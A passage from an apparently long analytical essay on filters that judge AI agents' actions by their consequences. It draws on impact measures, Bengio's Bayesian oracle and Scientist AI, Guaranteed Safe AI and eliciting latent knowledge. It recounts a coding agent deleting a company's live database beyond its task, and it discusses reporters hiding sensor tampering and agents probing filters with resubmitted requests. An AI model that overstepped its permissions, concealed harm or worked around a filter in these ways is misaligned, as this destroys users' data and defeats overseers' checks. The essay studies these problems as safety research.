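This method also weakens the first premise, that a filter can prevent harm only by blocking an action beforehand. Railway now accepts the deletion request, whatever is on the volume, but waits two days before making it permanent. In that time people can find out whether the deletion was a mistake by noticing that bookings are missing, so they don't have to predict the loss. Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. With the delay, he could probably have restored the volume himself, and his customers would have had their records back before Saturday morning.

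How much a delay helps depends on how quickly people notice mistakes. If they notice half of the remaining mistakes each day, a 48-hour delay lets them catch 75%. In an archive that people rarely open, they might take a month to notice half of the mistakes, and at that rate a 48-hour delay would let them catch fewer than 5%. The engineer who sets the delay therefore has to estimate how people use the data, but doesn't have to predict what any particular deletion will do.

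Delaying a deletion can fail to prevent some losses even when someone notices in time. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that keeps deleted items for 30 days. Users can empty it immediately, so an agent with that permission could skip the delay. Deleting a project also cancels any training jobs running on it, and restoring the project a minute later may not bring back their unfinished work. Railway's delay likewise preserves the data but doesn't keep the service running, so a rental firm has no access to its bookings until someone restores the volume.

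Trial runs avoid the interruption by letting an agent make its mistakes in a copy of the system. In tests by Wu and colleagues, judging commands by their observed effects led to far fewer needless blocks than judging them by forecasts. But the copy has to include everything the command will affect. A request to delete a volume at Railway would leave the sandbox and delete the real volume, unless the sandbox blocked the request or contained an imitation of Railway. Someone therefore has to know where the copy ends. PocketOS's staging environment was itself a copy of its system, and in the explanation that ITPro quotes, the agent's model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though that may not be why it acted.

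Human confirmation relies on a person's prediction instead of a program's. Crane wants destructive operations to require a step that an agent can't complete, such as a reply to a text message. That would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because nobody at the company wanted a volume deleted. But if Crane had been expecting the agent to remove an old disk, the message would have helped only if it identified the volume. People who receive many such requests stop reading them carefully, so confirmation is more likely to work if it is rare. To keep it rare, the system must first pick out the actions that need it.

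### Acts that nobody can undo

Some actions cause harm immediately. If an agent posts a customer's medical record on a public website, people who have read it will still know what it says after the page is deleted. A trial run would show that the record was about to leave the company, but not who would read it or what they would do. Holding messages before sending them can help, but holding every message for 48 hours would make the agent useless for answering a customer waiting at a rental counter.

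Whether a disclosure is reversible also depends on what the agent disclosed. If the agent posts a password, the company can make it useless by changing it, provided nobody has used it yet, but a patient's medical history can't be changed. A filter that treats all outgoing text as irreversible will stop ordinary emails, but to treat some text as reversible, it has to know what the text contains and what others could do with it.

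To call an action reversible is to predict that someone will be able to restore what matters afterwards. A filter that relied on Railway's documentation would have made the wrong prediction for PocketOS. But predicting whether data can be recovered is narrower than predicting the harm from losing it, which depends on details such as who is renting cars on a Saturday. A company can also make the prediction come true by keeping the data. Once Railway's engineers have built the delay, a filter needs only the fact that `volumeDelete` can be undone for two days.

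Judging one action at a time can still fail when losses build up. Suppose a company keeps 30 daily backups and an agent overwrites the oldest one each night. Each overwrite seems harmless because 29 older copies remain. But if the database was corrupted without anyone noticing, every good copy is gone after 30 nights.

### Penalising change

Another approach limits how much an agent changes, without specifying which changes are harmful. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), proposed "whitelisting". The agent keeps a list of permitted changes to objects and incurs a penalty for all others. It assigns probabilities to what each object it tracks might be. Suppose it is 95% sure an object is a vase and, after it moves a box, 95% sure the same object is a heap of shards. About 90 percentage points have shifted from "vase" to "shards", and the penalty is proportional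 to that shift unless the list permits vases to become shards.

In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases on its way to the goal. The agent with the whitelist reached every goal without breaking any, as long as its simulated sensors were reasonably accurate. If the whitelist is incomplete, the agent misses opportunities but does not become dangerous. A list of permitted operations has the same advantage.

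TurnTrout also lists serious failures. Passing a magnet over a hard drive would incur no penalty, because the drive would still be a drive. The PocketOS deletion was this kind of loss, since what mattered was the information on the disk. If damage happens slowly enough, the agent may mistake it for sensor noise. The agent is also "clingy", meaning that it tries to stop people from making changes that aren't on the list. TurnTrout calls the question of which effects an agent is responsible for "a gaping hole in the heart of impact measures".

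Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, penalises an agent for closing off possibilities. As TurnTrout summarises it, the measure depends on the proportion of initially reachable states that are still reachable after the agent acts. In its simplest form,

penalty = 1 − (states still reachable) / (states reachable before).

Suppose a company has two volumes, a live database and an abandoned disk. Each can be attached to a service, detached or deleted, and the company can attach and detach them freely, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 reachable states. If deletion is permanent, deleting the abandoned disk leaves only the three states of the live volume, and the penalty is 1 − 3/9, or about 0.67. Deleting the live database instead leaves only the three states of the abandoned disk, so the penalty is the same. A filter that blocked actions above some penalty would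 have to allow both deletions or block both.

With Railway's 48-hour delay, all nine states stay reachable after either deletion, so the penalty is zero for both. Yet deleting the live database would leave the rental firms without records until someone restored it. The company could correct this by giving more weight to states where the live database is running, but to choose the weights it would have to decide what matters to its customers, which the measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

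The penalty also requires prediction. To calculate it before an action, a filter has to predict which state the action will lead to and which states will be reachable from there. Predicting the reachable states is harder than the forecasting most outcome rules require. Someone must also decide which differences between states to ignore. TurnTrout adds that even a perfect simulator of the universe would not be enough if the definition were taken literally, because no action allows a return to exactly the same arrangement of matter.

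Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues published in 2020, compares the agent's ability to achieve certain goals instead of comparing states. The agent should remain able to achieve these goals while pursuing a different one. If one of them is "show a customer's booking", deleting the live database makes it unattainable but deleting the abandoned disk doesn't, so the measure distinguishes the two deletions. This works only because someone included a goal that depends on the bookings, and a filter would still have to predict how each command affects that goal.

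*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) reports that these measures still apply only to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds. They require an agent to observe the state of its environment, and researchers have done little work on environments that the agent can only partly observe. A coding agent works in such an environment, because it can't see inside most of the systems it calls.

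### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Osogami proposes ignoring states and counting actions to prevent human extinction and irreversible global catastrophes. The proposal relies on actions because developers know which ones an agent can take, while nobody knows which features of the world would indicate that such an event was coming. Under the simplest version of the rule, agents may take *T* actions in a row without human involvement once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk, whatever the starting state.

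The reasoning depends on two assumptions:

1. No single action causes a catastrophe if the agent takes it from a state that low-risk sequences can lead to.
2. Sequences of *T* − 1 actions are themselves very low in risk and lead only to such states.

Osogami also gives a mathematical version. Let *g*(*z*) be an unknown measure of the risk of a sequence *z*, which is acceptable if *g*(*z*) ≤ 0. Suppose that similar sequences have similar risks, so that for some distance *d* between sequences,

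|*g*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*)| ≤ *d*(*z*, *z′*).

If experience shows that *g*(*z′*) ≤ −1 for some sequence *z′*, then every sequence within a distance of 1 is acceptable, because its risk is at most −1 + 1 = 0. If distance is measured as the difference in length, any sequence with one more action than *z′* is within that distance.

This choice of distance is a weak point because any two sequences of the same length are at distance zero. The inequality therefore implies that they are equally risky, even if one reads three files and the other deletes three volumes. The argument still works if one applies it only to the worst sequence of each length and assumes that its risk rises by at most 1 with each additional action. But then the evidence has to cover the worst sequence. With 100 possible actions, there are 10²⁰ sequences of ten, and experience covers only the few that agents choose.

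Experience is also slow to rule out rare disasters. If agents complete 10,000 independent runs without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Osogami wants regulators to raise the limit gradually as such evidence accumulates, and accepts that this will slow the spread of autonomous agents.

The first assumption brings back act rules. Osogami would exclude inherently dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, from the set available to the agent, so that each remaining action is harmless under normal conditions. To protect a company's data, the set would have to exclude even a single `volumeDelete` request. It would also have to exclude running scripts, because running `cleanup.py` would count as one action and could delete hundreds of volumes. Osogami answers that an agent is not ready for deployment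 if its actions are so open-ended that nobody can ensure each one is safe, a standard that would rule out most current coding agents.

A program can enforce the limit just by counting the agent's actions. Developers would tell a regulator which actions the agent can take, how many it may take in a row and what evidence supports that number. Counting becomes harder when agents pass work to one another, because the count must then include all their actions. Osogami has no solution for agents whose actions combine by chance.

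When an agent reaches its action limit, a person has to decide whether it may continue. With a limit of 20 actions, a task that takes 200 would stop nine times. Each time, the person would need to judge what the agent had done and what it was likely to do next. If people approve these requests out of habit, the limit slows the task without making it much safer.

### What each method still requires

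| Method | What someone must still know | Who must know it | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Which operations a task needs, and whether each is acceptable | The author of the list, which may be a language model | Steps nobody anticipated, and free use of code on live systems |
| Reversible actions | What people can restore, and how soon they will notice a mistake | The service's engineers and its users | Immediate deletion and, if the system holds messages, quick replies |
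| Penalties for change | Which states or goals each action will leave within reach | The agent or filter, before every action | Clean-up and other permanent changes that people want |
| Limits on action sequences | Whether single actions are harmless and shorter sequences have been safe | Developers, regulators and the person who takes over | Long tasks without supervision, and open-ended actions |

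Penalties for change make the weakest case against the second premise, because they replace the standard of harm and the filter still has at least as much to predict. The best case comes from narrow permissions and reversible actions, either of which would have protected PocketOS's data without a prediction about that particular volume. They work because engineers change the environment in advance so that fewer of the agent's actions can do lasting damage. This makes part of an open environment more like the water tank, where a designer can list what might happen.

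The more often an agent has to act outside its sandbox, the more prediction is still needed. In OpenAI's example with Codex, the sandbox left only about 7% of actions for Auto-review to judge, but those actions reached outside the sandbox, where mistakes are hardest to contain.

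## A filter that predicts harm but pursues no goals

The fourth premise was that anyone who has built a filter with broad understanding, the right standard of harm and truthful verdicts has already solved much of the alignment problem. The main reply is that predicting an outcome does not require wanting it. A weather model can forecast a flood accurately without having any preference about floods. If developers could build a filter that only predicts, it would have no goals for them to get right.

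*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives some of the mathematics for such a filter.

### Competing theories of the world

Their filter uses many world models, which they call theories. They compare it to a committee whose members each hold a different theory that fits the data so far. One member is right, but nobody knows which, and a majority vote could overrule that member. The most pessimistic forecast can't underestimate the risk, because it predicts at least as much risk as the right member's forecast.

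Since some theories are more plausible than others, the filter gives each theory τ a weight. It updates the weights with Bayes' rule as data *D* comes in:

P(τ | *D*) ∝ P(τ) × P(*D* | τ).

P(τ) is the theory's starting weight, and P(*D* | τ) is the probability the theory assigns to the data. A theory therefore gains weight when it assigns the data a higher probability than rival theories do.

Suppose an agent proposes a `volumeDelete` request, and the filter has three theories about the volume.

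| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An abandoned disk | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Test data that someone may still need | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| A live production database | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |

The last column adds up to about 0.05, which is the average forecast. A filter that blocks actions with a risk above 0.1 (the right threshold depends on the stakes) will allow the deletion if it uses the average and block it if it uses the worst case, 0.9.

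Bengio and colleagues propose two rules that fall between these. The first uses the forecast of the theory with the largest product of weight and probability of harm. Here that is the production theory, so the estimate is 0.9 and the filter blocks the deletion. If the production theory's weight fell below about 0.0056 while the second theory's stayed at 0.25, the second theory would have the largest product, the estimate would drop to 0.02, and the filter would allow the deletion.

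The second rule ranks the theories from highest to lowest weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and those above it. The filter then uses the worst forecast among the kept theories. The fractions here are 1, about 0.26 and 0.05. With α = 0.01, the filter keeps all three theories and blocks the deletion. With α = 0.1, it drops the production theory and allows the deletion.

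Better evidence can lead every rule to the same decision. Suppose the filter looks up the volume and finds that a service wrote to it within the last minute. If this finding had a probability of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.9 under the three theories, the production theory's weight rises from 0.05 to about 0.54. The average forecast becomes 0.49, and every rule blocks the deletion, whatever the value of α.

### What the bounds guarantee

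The guarantee for the first rule assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same unchanging source. Under that assumption, the true theory eventually has the largest weight, and from then on the rule never underestimates the true probability of harm. This is because the theory the rule selects has at least as large a product of weight and predicted probability of harm as the true theory. Its weight is no larger, so its predicted probability of harm must be at least as high.

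The result doesn't specify how much data is enough. An agent's observations also aren't independent, because they depend on what it did earlier. Their source can change too, as it did when Railway added its 48-hour delay.

The second rule doesn't need independent observations. Let P(τ*) be the starting weight of the true theory, and let δ be the chance of failure that the designers will accept. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

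α < δ × P(τ*),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the filter never drops the true theory. The worst forecast among the theories it keeps is then never lower than the true risk.

This guarantee can require a very small α. With 1,024 equally weighted theories and δ = 5%, α must be below about 0.00005, so a theory with hardly any weight can block an action. The designers also don't know P(τ*) unless all the theories start with equal weight, because they don't know which theory is true.

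Both guarantees require the true theory to be among those the filter considers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong otherwise, using a fair coin and a filter that considers only two biased ones. Suppose one theory is that heads comes up 90% of the time, and the other that it comes up 10% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. After five more heads than tails, the odds are 59,049 to one. The filter keeps swinging between near-certainty in one wrong theory and near-certainty in the other, however many tosses it observes. If heads meant harm, the filter's average forecast would sometimes be close to 0.1 when the true risk was 0.5.

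Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing, the weight can still concentrate on the theories closest to it. That doesn't help with the coin, because both theories are equally close. A theory can also fit ordinary observations best and still be wrong about a rare accident. If none of a filter's theories allowed for Railway keeping backups on the same volume as the data, they might all predict that PocketOS could restore its data. In an open environment, nobody can be sure the list of theories has no such gap.

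Another difficulty is that the data may show only whether someone recorded harm. While the records are accurate, a theory about actual harm and a theory about recorded harm make the same predictions, so their relative weights don't change. With a small enough α, the filter will probably keep both. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering with the records as harm, the filter can block an agent's first attempt to switch off the monitoring.

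### A test with an exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a bandit problem, a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever had a random set of up to ten features, which the agent could see. A lever's average payout was the number of its features that appeared on a hidden list. The filter treated each of the 1,024 possible lists as a theory and gave them all the same starting weight.

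The machine exploded if a single payout exceeded a limit, which the experimenters set at the best lever's expected payout. The most profitable levers were therefore also the most dangerous. The agent could pull a lever up to 25 times, and the filter removed any lever whose estimated risk was above a threshold. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and tested a "cheating" filter that had access to the hidden list.

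With a low enough threshold, the cheating filter allowed almost no explosions. With a threshold of 0.1 it allowed many, even though it had the true theory and therefore the true risk of every pull. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 pulls with a 10% risk each have about a 93% chance of causing an explosion. The same problem arises in Jackson and Smith's skier example.

The filter that averaged the forecasts prevented all explosions at low thresholds but allowed many at higher ones. It generally earned less than the cheating filter. With α close to 0, the second rule rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few levers and usually underestimated the risk of pulls with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At intermediate values of α, it performed about as well as averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward.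 The first rule was about as cautious as the second with a low α.

The test conditions were favourable, since the list of theories was short and always included the true one. Even so, the cautious rules didn't clearly outperform a simple average. They can guarantee few false negatives, but in this test they did so by blocking most of the agent's useful actions.

### Making the calculation feasible

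A computer can easily update 1,024 weights. But the number of theories doubles with each additional yes-or-no fact, so 100 facts would produce about 10³⁰ theories, far too many to check one by one. Bengio and colleagues list handling so many theories as an open problem, along with searching for a cautious theory each time the agent proposes an action. They suggest training neural networks to estimate the answers. They also suggest using partial theories, much as a person considering a risky action imagines a few ways it could go wrong.

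The guarantees would then need to account for the networks' errors, which is another open problem. The agent might also learn to find actions whose risk the networks underestimate, especially if it can keep submitting new versions of a blocked request.

The remaining problems are how to limit needless blocking and how to turn a plain-language description of harm into something a program can assign a probability to. For the second, Bengio and colleagues propose considering several interpretations of the description and weighting them like other theories. The filter could then account for uncertainty about what counts as harm as well as about the facts, but someone would still have to supply the description or examples.

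### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a broader system called Scientist AI, which would help with research and could also act as a filter on other companies' agents. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, is developing it. LawZero's safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), gives the most detailed account.

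The design has three stages:

1. A program rewrites the training data to separate claims from facts. The forum reply about deleted volumes would become "a Railway employee wrote that deletion through the API is permanent".
2. A predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given all this data. To explain the employee's reply, it has to consider whether deletion really is permanent as well as why the employee might say so.
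3. Ordinary code, which people can inspect, puts questions to the predictor and decides what to do with the answers. This code includes the filter.

The first stage should stop the predictor from just repeating what people say. This could have mattered in the PocketOS case, because Railway's documentation and its employee were both wrong about whether the data could be recovered. LawZero has specified what the rewriting program must achieve but has not provided a complete algorithm for it.

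The filter in the safety case decides whether to release one of the predictor's answers. It compares the probability of harm if it releases the answer with the probability if it withholds it. If those probabilities are *p*₁ and *p*₀, it withholds the answer when

ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀))

reaches a threshold. Like Richens and colleagues' definition of harm, this rule depends on a default, and Bengio and colleagues note that a filter for agents would need a safe default action to compare with.

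The formula measures relative changes more than absolute ones. Raising the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1% scores about 2.3, while raising it from 50% to 55% scores only about 0.2, although the second action adds more expected harm. A filter with a threshold of 1 would block the first and allow the second.

### Whether a strong predictor stays free of goals

LawZero bases its work on the idea that an AI system can understand the world to any depth without having preferences about what happens. One reason for doubt is that a system trained to predict accurately could learn to make the world more predictable. For example, a filter that forecasts outages would be right more often if its warnings caused them.

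Bengio and colleagues respond with a restriction on training called consequence invariance. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its training never rewards or penalises it for what happens after people use its answers. It can still learn to predict the effects of its own answers, but training gives it no incentive to bring about any of them. Developers may include later events in the data for a new version, but they must not choose between versions by how well each performed in use. This would rule out picking the filter that had prevented the most accidents.

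The formal version of the restriction has a gap, which Bengio and colleagues illustrate with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The system's published forecast affects which way the number moves. A predictor that satisfies the formal condition must treat mirror-image situations alike, so it can't always push the number towards 5, though it can always push the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

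A predictor might also acquire a goal by accident. Bengio and colleagues address this with a theorem about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit even with the filter in place. They group all possible predictors by how far their answers are, overall, from the correct probabilities. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let *C* be the most that training can multiply a group's share. Then

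P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either number directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one group could disprove a claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it.

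Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot gradually harms the mental health of 100 people, and the filter has to miss the danger 100 times for each person. If each miss had a probability of 1% and all were independent, the chance of 10,000 misses would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. The calculation does, though, and one false belief can cause many errors. A predictor that wrongly treated a certain manipulative style as harmless could miss the danger all 10,000 times without having any goal.

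The argument also doesn't apply to harms that a single wrong verdict can cause, such as the PocketOS deletion. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude honest mistakes due to limited data or computing power, and they also exclude the safety of agents built with the predictor. An agent could use even a predictor with no goals to compare plans and find the most effective way to do harm.

These exclusions make the safety case narrower than some of LawZero's public claims. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's research director Iulian Serban calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring advanced AI systems, although the same announcement lists most of these limits. The safety case supports the weaker claim that, if its assumptions hold, a predictor trained this way is unlikely to develop harmful goals. It leaves open whether the predictor's answers reveal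 everything it has learned.

The safety case proposes experiments but doesn't report any on a trained Scientist AI. On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate the main components at scale.

Even an honest, accurate predictor would be only one part of a filter. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, the evaluation of forecasts and the execution of actions. In Zhao and colleagues' kettle run, for example, the model identified the live power strip but rated the risk too low.

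### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, rely on proof more than on how a predictor was trained. Their framework requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, a program that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier must produce a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. The shield for the water tank fits this description, with its abstraction as the world model, its formula as the specification, and the program that solves the game as the verifier.

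The world model should cover every possible future effect that is relevant to the specification, but it doesn't have to describe anything else. For the rule "never cause loss of customer data", it should cover every way an action could lead to data loss. Where feasible, it should err on the side of including too much. Fodor's objection applies here, since almost any fact could turn out to be relevant.

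Learning such a model from data would avoid the need to write it by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a simplified model suitable for formal proofs while they learn to predict their environment. It cites earlier work that measured how far such simplified models depart from the original. The guarantee could include a measured error, but only for situations similar to those where the error was measured.

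The British research agency ARIA has funded the largest programme based on these ideas, with £59 million according to its *Safeguarded AI*. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy supply with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA hoped this would build support for allowing powerful AI to act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that first verifies the AI's output.

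That plan has changed considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then led the programme, explains that it cancelled a competition to fund a team to develop specialised AI because he expected general AI models to acquire most of the necessary abilities soon. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann writes that £18 million moved from that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

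The programme now puts cybersecurity first, and ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects in that area, including work on containing AI agents. It dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA made these decisions because of the speed of AI progress, so they aren't evidence that gatekeepers can't work. But they move the programme's first applications towards software, which people can often describe exactly. Ammann cites seL4, an operating system core that engineers had proved correct. It withstood sustained attacks by testers, including when it was running on a helicopter.

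The tools are still meant to cover more than software. Ammann wants them to handle specifications such as an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, which is close to Richens and colleagues' definition of harm. She also proposes monitoring a running system to check whether new observations fit the world model.

Proofs are another way to answer the fourth premise, because a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. An untrusted AI system could search for a proof that an action is safe, and a small, trusted program could check it. The AI system could have any goals, since an invalid proof would fail the check. But, as with the water tank's shield, the check would not reveal a mistake in the world model or the specification.

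Ammann therefore expects most of the remaining trust to depend on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. She wants AI systems to help write these too, but lists as an open question how much unaligned or unreliable systems can contribute.

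## Whether judging consequences already requires an aligned system

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what solving the alignment problem involves. The problem has four parts:

1. **Knowledge of the world:** the system can predict what an action will do.
2. **A right standard of harm:** it recognises which of the predicted results are bad, and how bad.
3. **Truthful reporting:** its answers match what it has worked out.
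4. **Motivation to act well:** it chooses good actions when it could choose others.

An agent that people could leave unsupervised needs all four parts. A filter needs only the first three if it has no goals, as LawZero intends for its predictor. The premise is therefore strong only if most of the difficulty lies in the first three parts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagree about much, but both think knowledge is easier to train than good motives. Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, which training then corrects. Nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal, because a system can do well on every test case and still pursue something else in other situations. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that AI systems learn what their actions will do more robustly than they learn to be nice.

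Forecasts can be corrected by checking them against what happened, which favours filters, but judgments of harm and the truthfulness of reports can't be corrected this way. If a filter forecasts that a volume will disappear and the volume is still there, the records show the mistake. But records can't correct a filter that doesn't count lost bookings as harm. Training a filter to report truthfully requires someone who can tell whether its reports are true.

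### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe how a system could predict a harm correctly and still give a reassuring answer. Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a camera and many other devices. An AI system operates the devices because people don't know how to operate them all. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show next from its images so far and a possible sequence of actions. The system searches for action sequences whose predicted video people would rate highly.

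Some of those sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still show a diamond on its pedestal. The predictor has to take the tampering into account to predict that video, so information about it must be somewhere in the predictor's calculations. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge, and the problem of getting a system to report it "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

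One remedy is to add a reporter, an extra piece of network that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, but this training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator answers from whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's calculations. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is on the pedestal. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

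| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after taping a photograph over the lens | An obvious photograph of the diamond | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering that no person could recognise | The diamond | No | Yes |

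People can label the first three cases correctly, and both reporters get all three right, so training on them gives no reason to expect one reporter rather than the other. Adding the fourth case would make things worse, because people would wrongly label it "yes" and the training would penalise the translator's correct answer.

A filter trained on human verdicts has the same problem. Before the PocketOS accident, anyone who labelled deletions using Railway's documentation would have marked them as irreversible. A filter that had learned about the off-site backups and reported that Railway could recover the data would have scored worse against those labels than one that repeated the documentation.

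### Attempts to tell the two reporters apart

Christiano and colleagues test each proposed solution by looking for one conceivable case in which it would fail. In one proposal, people tamper with the vault themselves and then label the results. Suppose a person could find 100 software flaws in the camera. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and believes the video. The operator's labels would be enough to detect a reporter that copies this observer, but not one that simulates an observer who checks all 100 flaws. The second reporter would still miss tampering that relies on physics people don't know.

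AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but training a network to predict well may take much less computing power than training one to explain the predictions. For example, a network might predict how a protein folds long before any system could explain why it folds that way. People would then know less than the predictor about the cases they label.

Other proposals penalise features that a human simulator is likely to have. A simulator needs a model of everything people believe, so penalising complexity might favour the translator. This could fail if a large predictor's concepts are very different from human ones, because translating them would also be complex. Another proposal compares a reporter's answers across cases. If two cases are nearly identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person would notice it, it is probably simulating a person. Christiano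 and colleagues suspect that a reporter could learn to pass such checks too, though they call their argument "very far from watertight".

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for a method that works in the worst case, so its counterexamples show how training could fail but don't measure how often it would. The paper says a reporter trained on easy questions could plausibly answer hard ones honestly too, since the predictor has already worked out the facts. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%.

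The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, later offered a prize for solutions. Some proposals added tests of how well a reporter helps to predict people, since a human simulator should do this well. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a human simulator whose workings are so scrambled that it does badly on those tests, so they can't distinguish it from a translator. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes explaining a model's predictions from its internal workings. The predictor normally forecasts an image of a diamond because diamonds stay where they are. If it made the same forecast for a different reason, that would be a warning sign, even if nobody could tell what had gone wrong.

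Language models already give answers that differ from what they have learned. *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* gives the extreme example of an AI system that says, in Danish, that it doesn't speak Danish. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says that asking a model is still the most common way to find out what it has learned. A predictive guardrail such as SafePred does much the same when it acts on the forecast its model writes.

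There is some evidence that developers can do better. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes models trained to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the text. Simple classifiers that took the models' internal activations as input could usually recover the right answer. But the researchers had created the errors themselves and could compare the results with correct answers, which nobody has for the cases in the fourth row of the table.

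Even a truthful reporter can mislead people who ask too narrow a question. *Is ELK enough?* describes a plan that feeds every sensor the data it would have received if the AI system had done nothing. If the diamond happens to stay in the vault, a truthful reporter will say so if asked, even though people can no longer check on it. Similarly, a filter that checked only whether customer data would survive could approve an agent's request to disable monitoring.

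Christiano and colleagues describe ELK as "much narrower" than alignment, because it leaves out questions such as what people value and what incentives powerful systems have. But they think it may contain most of the difficulty. If it does, a filter that needs truthful reporting in the hardest cases avoids much less of the alignment problem than its lack of goals suggests.

### Whether people can judge an AI system's output

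To train or test a filter, developers need a way to check its verdicts. Yudkowsky argues that people won't be able to do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is smarter than they are in the field where it works. The final effects of its outputs would depend on the real world, which people only partly understand. The system would also consider options that people hadn't thought of, and its plans would be useful because they relied on facts that people didn't know.

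Yudkowsky compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. That person would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics that nobody had discovered yet. He writes that an AI system whose actions people could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than people in the field where it acts.

A filter does not need full understanding, however. The thirteenth-century reader could have refused to install the machine in an occupied house until someone had tried it in an empty one. A filter's developers can also reject a plan because it depends on too many unknowns, but this would rule out many of the plans for which people wanted a powerful system.

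Christiano calls Yudkowsky's claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He replies that in almost every field of research and development, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. AI could also help people check, because developers can train some systems to raise convincing objections to what others propose. A person would then have to judge the objection, but may be able to do so even if they could never have found it themselves. He also expects AI systems to become useful at spotting problems with ideas well before the systems become catastrophically dangerous.

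In a footnote, though, Christiano lists difficulties similar to Yudkowsky's. An AI system might tamper with sensors by methods so unfamiliar that people couldn't recognise the tampering, however long they examined the proposed actions. Some bad actions might have no recognisable effects for many years. The two therefore agree that there can be plans people can't check, but disagree about how soon AI systems will produce them and how much reliable help people will have by then. Neither offers measurements, and Christiano notes that he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them.

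### Whether checking is easier than producing

Christiano's reply relies on the familiar observation that solving a set of equations can take hours, while checking a solution takes moments. Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, objects that this intuition comes from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is unsurprising that checking is the easier part. His counterexample is the halting problem. No method can determine for every program whether it stops, even though it is easy to write a program that does.

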